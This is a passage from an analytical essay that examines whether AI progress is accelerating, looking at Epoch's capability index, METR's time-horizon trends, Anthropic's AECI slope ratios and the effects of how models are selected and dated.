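Fitting two separate lines distinguishes the jump from the change in slope. By 9 June 2026, the reasoning line is about 18 points above the older line's extension, with 4.7 points from the initial jump and 13.5 from the steeper slope. Three months after the first reasoning models, the jump had contributed more than twice as many points as the slope. The evidence for a lasting change of pace therefore comes mostly from 2025 and 2026.

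The September analysis also accounts for uncertainty better than the first one. Epoch AI recalculated the index 500 times on resampled data and refitted both lines each time, so the uncertainty estimates for the slopes include the uncertainty in the scores.

The trend's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model gives a simple check for further acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, just above the upper limit of about 173.9 for that date. If the trend hadn't changed, a single new record would exceed the upper limit about 5% of the time. But Claude Fable 5.2 was the third record since the data ended, after Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the chance that at least one of three independent records would exceed the limit is about 14%.

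Bogaart and colleagues also report that a new way of calculating the index moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. They give Astra a score of 169, three points more than Lee reported at its release. They call Fable 5.2's score just one data point.

### False alarms in synthetic data

A test for acceleration should detect real changes of pace without reporting changes that didn't happen. Nobody knows the true pace of AI progress, so researchers can check a test's accuracy only on simulated data. Ho and colleagues ran such a check before Epoch's first study.

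The test used simulated models whose abilities rose along a straight line and then, in some runs, suddenly rose two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of the benchmarks kept rising at its original pace. In the example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The program receives only the benchmark scores, from which it estimates the models' abilities, finds the frontier and fits a line with one bend. It reports an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it passes a threshold.

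With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

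Ho and colleagues then ran the program on data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They conclude that the method can flag possible accelerations for further study but can't determine by itself whether they are real.

A false alarm rate of 38% makes a positive result much weaker evidence of acceleration. Suppose one observation period in five contains a real doubling, and the program detects 90% of these doublings. Out of 100 periods, it would report 18 real accelerations and about 30 false ones, so only 37% of its alarms would be correct.

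The detection times are probably optimistic too. Every model in the simulation lies close to the trend, so about 15 models near the frontier are released every three months, whereas most models in Epoch's index score far below the best one and only about two set new records in that time. The example noise level is also lower, equivalent to about 1.2 ECI points, compared with 1.8 for the leading models of mid-2026 and considerably more for those of 2023.

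On real data, the same program found a bend in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. This was just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so the program would not have reported the 2024 acceleration. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. Ho and colleagues also note that the method looks for a single sudden break, while a real acceleration might build up gradually.

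### A placebo test

The false alarm rate from synthetic data doesn't apply directly to Epoch's result, because the real index has different release dates and very uneven errors. A placebo test would measure the rate under the actual conditions. It runs the full analysis on invented histories in which progress never changed, just as a drug trial gives some patients a pill with no active ingredient. For the first study it would work like this:

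1. Keep the release dates of all 149 models.
2. Draw a steady frontier that rises 10.9 points a year, the slope of the straight line through the 17 records.
3. Place each model below that frontier by a shortfall drawn at random from the real ones.
4. Add a random error to each score, based on that model's own interval. The standard deviation is about 5.5 points for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-5 Pro.
5. Take the running maximum and search for the best bend, exactly as in the real analysis.
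6. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the bend improves AIC by at least 5.2 and gives a slope ratio of at least 1.85.

If that happened in 2% of the histories, steady progress would be a poor explanation for Epoch's result. If it happened in 30%, the result would be weak evidence of acceleration. Running the same procedure on histories with a true doubling built in would show how often the test detects a real acceleration.

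Epoch did not report a placebo test in any of its three analyses. A standard formula gives a rough answer for a simplified version without simulation, assuming that the 17 records scatter around a straight line with independent errors of equal variance. A bend as clear as the one Epoch found would then appear in roughly 4% of histories with a constant pace, and half of those bends would be slowdowns. Some bend would have a lower AIC than a straight line in up to about 30% of constant-pace histories, because the search tries so many dates. A lower AIC alone is therefore weak evidence of a change of pace, but the size of the improvement in Epoch's data is harder to explain by chance.

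The true rate could be higher, because the simplified version leaves out the running maximum and the larger errors in the early scores. Errors of 5 points were common in 2023 but not in 2025, so a flat stretch after a score that is too high by chance is more likely near the start of the series. A flat stretch there makes later progress look like an acceleration.

Small models largely dropped out of the index after 2024, so newer models tend to be closer to the frontier than older ones. Step 3 preserves this change if each shortfall is drawn from models of the same year, but removes it if all shortfalls are drawn from the same pool. Running both versions would show whether the changing mix of models affects the frontier.

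The index's new scoring method should make step 4 more realistic. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and compares models directly. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Such comparisons account for errors shared by two models. A placebo test needs information about these shared errors to decide which model would have held the record.

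## METR's time horizon and the choice of models behind it

Epoch AI's first test for a change in trend also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. METR's own estimates of the doubling time range from about seven months to about three. New models account for some of that range, and changes in the tasks and the period covered account for the rest.

### Which models METR tests

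METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, so it can't test every release. It tries to cover notable models and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. It sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had no METR time horizon, although both were among the leading models when they were released. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

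METR also tests models well below the frontier, including several from DeepSeek and Alibaba. On the tasks it used until the end of 2025, it measured 33 models, and about half of them set no record.

METR's trend line includes only what it calls "SoTA models", short for "state of the art". In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, in a version it calls Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) listed 17 SoTA models among the 33 with results on the older tasks, and 11 among the 14 it had tested on the new ones. METR didn't define the term further, but it appears to mean models that set a new time-horizon record when they were released. Epoch's copy of the older results contains exactly 17 such models if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are dated to their first releases, in March 2022 and May 2024.

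The slopes also match METR's. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes METR's method as an ordinary regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. This regression gives a doubling time of 166 days for the record-setters since 2023, and METR reports 165. For all 17 record-setters, with GPT-2 dated to February 2019, it gives 196 days, the same as METR's figure.

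METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), may have used a slightly looser rule for frontier models. It classed all 13 models it tested as frontier models, but only 11 models released by then set a record in the later data. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so it leaves out systems that laboratories have not released.

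### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected, from little data, that growth had sped up in 2024. When they left out the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate.

By August 2025 there were more models to compare. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The January 2026 release then gave these doubling times, in days:

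| Models in the fit | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Every row in the column for the older tasks uses the same tasks, so the differences between rows show the effect of the period. The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, so the acceleration appeared before METR changed its tasks.

The size of the acceleration is less certain. The selection rule that reproduces METR's figures for 2019 and 2023 gives a doubling time of 132 days for the record-setting models since 2024, instead of METR's 109. METR may have selected different models for the 109-day figure. The pace since 2024 is 1.8 times the long-run pace if the doubling time is 109 days, and 1.5 times if it is 132.

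Differences across a row mostly reflect the change in tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That is a 21% shorter doubling time, which means progress is 26% faster, though METR describes it as 20% more rapid.

The list of models changed at the same time, since METR retested only 14 of the 33. Some were no longer available, and others had been so far from the frontier that METR didn't expect them to affect the trend. To separate the two changes, an analyst can use only models with results on both sets of tasks. METR's comparison table has six record-setters of this kind:

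| Model | Older tasks (minutes) | Newer tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

A line through these six models has a doubling time of 172 days on the older tasks and 137 on the newer ones. The pace is again 26% faster, even though the models and release dates are the same, so the new tasks explain essentially all of the change between the two versions. They lowered the horizons of the weak models and raised those of the strong ones, which made the line steeper.

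METR also replaced the software that runs its tests, but this made little difference. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and each model's horizon differed by only a few minutes between the two.

The long-run figure stayed at 196 days because METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These early models are so far from the rest that they largely determine the slope.

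Curve-fitting can also change the trend. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in a setting that penalises steep success curves. The mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so January's doubling times were probably slightly too short.

METR's November 2026 update changed both the models and the tasks. It added some tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week.

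A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, looks like an acceleration compared with January's 131 days for models since 2023, but a slowdown compared with the 89 days for models since 2024. An analyst would again need to compare the same models on both sets of tasks to find out how much the newer models contributed. The January change alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which is more than two months of progress at the November pace.

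### Five days in November 2025

A single model at the end of the trend line can also change the estimate. The following example uses results from the older tasks because Epoch's copy of them includes all 33 models, although METR has since replaced those results.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June 2024 with a horizon of 18.7 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, came out 517 days later, on 19 November 2025, with a horizon of 162 minutes. The doubling time between the two is

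517 / log₂(162 / 18.7) = 166 days, or 5.5 months

Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. Ending the calculation there gives a doubling time of 132 days, or 4.3 months. This raises the measured pace by 26%, as much as when METR replaced its tasks, though AI progress can't have sped up that much in five days.

(METR's January table lists Codex-Max at 173 minutes, which would make the first result 5.3 months.)

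The result is also very uncertain, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Using the low end gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, and using the high end gives 2.8 months. The low end is below GPT-5's 137 minutes, so Claude Opus 4.5 might not have set a record.

A regression is less sensitive to the last model because it uses all the records in between. There are 11 record-setters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5:

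| Last model | First and last models only | Regression on all records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 months | 4.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 at 109 minutes | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,225 minutes | 2.8 months | 3.8 months |

Adding Claude Opus 4.5 now raises the pace by only 6%. With n evenly spaced records, an error in the last one changes the regression slope by this fraction of the change in a slope based on two models:

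6(n − 1) / (n(n + 1))

The fraction is 1 for two records and 0.45 for 11 evenly spaced ones. Here it is 0.39 because the records are unevenly spaced. The last record still has more influence than one in the middle, and it is often the least certain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the older tasks and 1.5 times on the newer ones. The ratio fell mostly because GPT-5's measured horizon was longer on the newer tasks.

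The same thing happened with the next Claude model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of roughly 5 hours. Those two estimates alone imply a doubling every two months. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no growth to a doubling every three weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

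### Adding the models that set no record

Epoch's table lists another 13 models from the same 17 months that did not set a record, going by the dates in the table. They include weaker models from leading laboratories, such as o4-mini, which had a horizon of 77 minutes, and open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking had a horizon of 54 minutes in November 2025, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in February of that year.

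| Models in the fit | Number | Doubling time | Height of the line in March 2025 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 11 | 4.6 months | 61 minutes | 97% |
| All models | 24 | 4.3 months | 39 minutes | 64% |
| All except Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o | 22 | 5.3 months | 45 minutes | 62% |

Pooling the models lowers the line by about a third, which puts it roughly three months behind the frontier. It makes the slope only slightly steeper.

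That agreement is partly luck. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had a horizon of 5 minutes in September 2024, and GPT-4o had one of 9 minutes. Both are near the start of the period, so they lower the left end of the fitted line. Without them, the doubling time rises to 5.3 months. GPT-4o falls within the period only because Epoch dates it by the version METR tested, from November 2024, rather than by its first release in May.

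A pooled METR trend also reflects METR's choices, because its non-record models are the ones someone at METR found worth testing rather than a sample of all releases.

### Does the selection make the line straight?

*How to game the METR plot*, a widely discussed critique, argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. It says that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier, and that laboratories train their models on the kinds of task METR uses. It adds that METR's logistic curve turns similar small gains in accuracy into similar percentage increases in the horizon.

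The post also points out that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between 1 and 4 hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Solving one or two more of those tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably.

In the comments on the post, a METR employee replied that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend, because other curves produce one too. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' average scores on the tasks rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then leaned towards thinking that the logistic curve doesn't matter.

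These replies don't address the choice of models, but Epoch's table offers some evidence on it. A straight line explains 97% of the variation in horizons among the record-setters, but only 64% among all 24 models. Selecting record-setters therefore makes the trend look much more regular than it is for AI models in general. The selection doesn't create the growth, though, because horizons double at a similar pace when all 24 models are pooled.

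Selecting only record-setting models guarantees that the time horizons rise from one model to the next, but it doesn't determine the pace. The horizons could rise quickly for a year and then hardly at all. As Nguyen and Fithian note in their reanalysis of METR's data, METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding.

It is harder to tell from these data whether that growth is accelerating. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fitted about equally well but made very different predictions.

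Task lengths could also have produced some of the apparent acceleration. On the older tasks, the frontier time horizon rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024. This rise covered most of the 2-to-30-minute range in which Nguyen and Fithian found tasks almost equally hard for AI, and it happened just when the trend seemed to speed up.

### What the reanalyses varied

ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time changes by less than 10% does not resolve all of these doubts, because it concerns only METR's treatment of the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler allowed for people who tried a task and failed, for averages based on only a few attempts, and for tasks that nobody completed, where METR had used an estimate. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

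The reanalysis did not vary the choice of models or replace the tasks, though either change can affect the estimated doubling time more than the human times do. New tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, and leaving two weak models out of the pooled fit lengthened it by 22%.

ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with METR's public data. If it did, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. This would compress the upper end of the scale, making the estimated doubling time too long and progress look slower than it was.

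Other critics doubt that the trend applies outside METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. Real research work may therefore be speeding up less than METR's trend suggests, although four months is a short period and the two measures use different tasks.

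## One company's frontier, the industry's frontier and unreleased models

The industry's frontier can start rising faster even if no laboratory speeds up. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 130 and gains 8 points a year, while laboratory B's best model scores 120 and gains 16. B catches up after 15 months, when both score 140. The industry's frontier follows A's line until then and B's line afterwards. An analyst who plots only the best available model therefore finds a slope ratio of 2, with a bend at month 15, although both laboratories kept a constant pace.

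The frontier of several steady laboratories can bend upward but never downward. If laboratory i starts at aᵢ and gains bᵢ points a year, the frontier is

F(t) = the largest of the values aᵢ + bᵢ × t

If each laboratory's score follows a straight line over time, the industry's frontier is convex, meaning that its value halfway between any two dates is no higher than the average of its values on those dates. The laboratory that leads at the halfway date has a score there equal to the average of its own scores on the two outer dates. The frontier on the outer dates is at least as high as that laboratory's scores, so the average of the frontier's values is at least as high as the halfway score.

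If five laboratories each improve at a steady rate, the industry's frontier can bend at most four times, because each new leader must be improving faster than the one it overtakes. The frontier also can't rise faster than the fastest-improving laboratory, so overtaking can double the frontier's rate of improvement only if some laboratory was already improving at least twice as fast as the early leader. A downward bend would be more informative, because it requires at least one laboratory to slow down or stop releasing models.

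The industry frontier can also hide a real acceleration. Suppose B had been 10 points behind A and rising at the same pace, and then doubled its pace. The industry frontier would have kept rising at A's pace for another 15 months, until B caught up, and an analyst using it would have dated the acceleration more than a year too late.

Total revenue can also accelerate while each company grows at a constant rate. If a company with 90% of sales triples its revenue every year and a rival with the other 10% grows tenfold, the total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this happening as Anthropic's share of AI revenue grew, and asks whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it had little market share left to take from OpenAI. The same doubt applies to capability,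 because a laboratory that is catching up can copy methods others have already tried, and that source of progress runs out when it takes the lead.

### Anthropic's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview

An analyst can exclude the effect of laboratories overtaking one another by following only one. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) and a slope ratio calculated from it.

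Anthropic combined its own test results with Epoch's public data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests link the two parts, which is one reason AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. For each Claude model, Anthropic kept the highest score at any thinking or effort setting. It then kept only the models that set a new record, fitted a line on each side of a breakpoint and calculated the ratio of the two slopes.

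Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

A range this wide is normal when only one model is far above the old trend. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every three months and each one gains 2.5 points, or 10 points a year. The newest model then gains 7.5 points. If both lines include the model at the breakpoint, the earlier slope is always 10, but the later slope varies:

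| Breakpoint | Models in the later line | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model before the newest | 2 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Two models before | 3 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Three models before | 4 | 16 | 1.6 |

The choice of breakpoint can nearly double the ratio, though the only unusual event is a single large step. The table would look the same if that step were the start of a lasting tripling of the pace. Only later models can show whether the step was a one-off, and Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

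To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. The recalculations show how much the score depends on individual benchmarks in Anthropic's collection, but not how a different collection would change it. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

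Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It described the slope ratio as relatively stable under these changes, but wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. Both statements can be true if the trend bends upward in every version, but by very different amounts. In that case, the direction of the change is much better established than any particular ratio.

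Anthropic also checked whether the newest model always looks exceptional, for example because a lucky score made it a record-setter. It recalculated the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. If most earlier models had also looked like a break in the trend when they were new, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic described this walk-forward check but did not report how often earlier models had shown a false break.

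Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but not that AI had doubled the pace. The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that AI hadn't helped them significantly. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different in kind. The measured speed-up reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it couldn't show how much the model would contribute to its successors.

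### Claude Opus 4.7 and the rule that only records count

Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, continued Anthropic's older trend. Because it was weaker than Mythos Preview, it did not set a record and, under Anthropic's rule, could not affect the slope ratio.

Fitting only record-setters can triple the slope ratio, as the made-up laboratory shows. Suppose its models score 140, 142.5, 145, 147.5 and 150 in the first year, and the exceptional model scores 157.5 in month 15. In month 18 the laboratory releases another model, which scores 155, exactly on the old trend. With a breakpoint at month 12 and only record-setters in the fit, the slope ratio is 3. With the last model included, the later line is fitted to 150, 157.5 and 155, and its slope is 10 points a year, the same as in the first year, so the ratio is 1.

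The rule therefore includes a model that beats the record, which can raise the slope, but excludes a model on the old trend as long as that trend is below the record. If the next record takes a year to arrive, the later slope will include that year, which partly corrects the imbalance, but the ratio stays high until then.

There is still a good reason to leave out Opus 4.7. Mythos was a new and larger family of models, and Opus 4.7 belonged to the family below it, so a lower score for Opus 4.7 doesn't mean that the best system got worse. But the difference in size also casts doubt on the jump to Mythos Preview. The last points before it were smaller Opus models, so the jump combines an increase in size with whatever progress Anthropic made in between.

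Later system cards continued to report acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for a later Haiku model gave a figure of about 1.7, and the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Both figures are below the lowest ratio for Mythos Preview, as one would expect if the first estimates partly measured a jump, although the calculations may also differ in other ways.

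### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

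METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI frontier had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Across METR's alternative choices of analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is close to no acceleration and falls below the confidence interval, which starts at 1.5 but assumes the main analysis is right. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that a ratio near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

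One of the alternatives included models from all developers and gave a ratio of only 1.4. METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making Anthropic look further behind than it was.

METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

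Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

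### Unreleased models and their dates

METR's series included models that Anthropic had not released. Including them removes the release delay, which brings the measurement closer to underlying capability. Anthropic's staff, for example, began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April.

The comparison becomes uneven if unreleased models appear only in the recent period. The earlier line then tracks what Anthropic had released, while the later line ends with what it had built. Suppose that models normally come out d years after they are ready, that the recent period lasts L years and that the true slope ratio is r. Ending the line with an unreleased model instead of a released one raises the measured ratio by about

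r × d / L

With a delay of 42 days, a recent period of one year and a true ratio of 1.8, the increase is 0.2. Mowshowitz reports that adding the internal models raised the estimate by the same amount, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The match may be a coincidence, because the two estimates come from different dates and METR also made other choices. Still, an ordinary release delay could explain the whole difference.

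A 42-day release delay can't explain most of the acceleration. For the delay to produce a ratio of 1.9 over one year of steady progress, Anthropic's normal delay would have to be about 11 months. The distortion is greater over shorter periods. If the recent period were only three months, a 42-day delay would produce a ratio of almost 1.5 even if progress were steady.

The choice of dates can also change the slope between two models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April. The interval is about two months, but it shrinks to less than three weeks if it ends when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, which makes the same gain look three times as steep. To be consistent, an analyst would also have to date Opus 4.6 by its first internal use, and score the early version of Mythos Preview separately instead of using the finished model's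 score.

METR's chart separates some early versions from finished ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts, describes entries named "Mythos Preview Early", "Model 2", "Model 3 Early", "Model 3" and "Model 4". Model 2 and Model 3 Early have the same dates as public models, and dprkay took them to be other versions built on the same pre-trained base as those models. Their scores differ from the public models' scores by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year.

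These extra versions add little independent evidence, but they raise the chance that one sets a record by luck. A fairer series would use one version of each model and apply the same dating rule from 2024 onwards. Another option is to leave unreleased models out of both periods, though the result would then describe products rather than research.

### Two laboratories, two speed-ups

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by explaining the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index without appealing to AI assistance. On this account, the acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, which roughly doubled its pace when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025.

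nostalgebraist finds that the pace of progress doubled only once at each company. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration, the industry might now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's doubling may reflect the same change OpenAI had gone through earlier, the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited the 2024 doubling to AI coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

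Scores in Epoch AI's September table are consistent with the first part of this argument. Each row of the calculation below uses three models. Anthropic's row uses Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. The industry's row replaces Opus 4.5 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days earlier and had a higher score.

| Frontier | Points a year, February 2024 to November 2025 | Points a year, November 2025 to June 2026 | Slope ratio |
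|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.5 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| All developers | 15.5 | 16.9 | 1.1 |

Since both rows begin and end with the same models, the two frontiers gained the same number of points over the whole period. The ratios differ only because Anthropic was 3 points behind Google in November 2025. Anthropic sped up to close that gap, while the industry frontier's pace hardly changed. METR also found a higher ratio for Anthropic (1.9) than for all developers (1.4), and catching up is a simple explanation to add to the two METR gives.

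The table also illustrates METR's suggestion that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's score by 3 points would almost remove the acceleration.

OpenAI may have sped up more than once. Its ordinary models improved by 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12.0 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the pace barely changed. Switching to the more expensive Pro versions after o1 gives 9.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 Pro and 21.0 from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, a second doubling that started at about the same time as Anthropic's. Each rate is based on two scores, and part of the difference comes from using more computing power on each answer. Still, nostalgebraist's argument that the two companies sped up at different times depends on which OpenAI models are counted.

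The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's breakpoint. The later change would therefore have to come from expanding this kind of training or learning to do it well, rather than from adopting it. That is plausible, but only data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning could confirm it, and outsiders don't have enough.

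Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that the pace of progress roughly doubled. Davidson attributes part of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier, and most of it to AI doing more of the research.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, looks for the effect of AI assistance at OpenAI. If AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have benefited too, since its models were not far behind. OpenAI's data showed roughly a tenfold rise in researchers' use of AI since July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 counts this as evidence against METR's conclusion. The evidence is fairly weak because AI might help researchers choose better experiments instead of running more of them, and the two companies may not have adopted AI at the same speed.

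### Redrawing METR's chart

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's AECI chart with different selections of models. One version contained only public models, another followed the largest family at each date (first Opus, then Mythos), and others were limited mainly to Opus models.

Mowshowitz notes that an analyst who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped once with Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but thinks the internal models rule this out. METR's recent trend rises 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the older pace, so the older pace was about 15. If the jump had been the only change, capability would have risen 7 or 8 points in the six months after Mythos Preview, compared with 14 or 15 on the faster trend. The internal models followed the faster trend closely enough for METR to reject a jump as the only change.

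This argument holds only if the models after the jump are dated consistently. If the series switches from released to unreleased models during those six months, the switch itself adds some slope. A six-week delay amounts to about 3 points at the recent pace, nearly half the difference between the two predictions.

dprkay's preferred description combines both changes. With Sonnet models left out, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data well. This gives a smaller lasting acceleration than METR's 1.9, from largely the same chart.

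A second version allows time for a new model to affect research, because training the next model takes months and researchers need to learn how to use the one they have. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio rose slightly to 1.69.

With the Mythos models removed as well, the recent models surprisingly rise 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos trend of 27 to 29. (dprkay kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet in this version because they had no Opus counterparts, but they made almost no difference.) The smaller Opus family can't keep gaining on the larger Mythos models indefinitely, or it would soon overtake them. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trained Opus on Mythos's outputs, a technique called distillation, which would let Opus recover quickly after falling behind. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation,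 because Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos trend.

An analyst who chose Opus models to avoid the jump in size would therefore measure another one-off effect, which makes the acceleration look larger. Claude Opus 4.7, however, stayed on the old trend, so the result for the Opus family depends heavily on whether the series ends with Opus 4.7 or continues to Opus 5.5.

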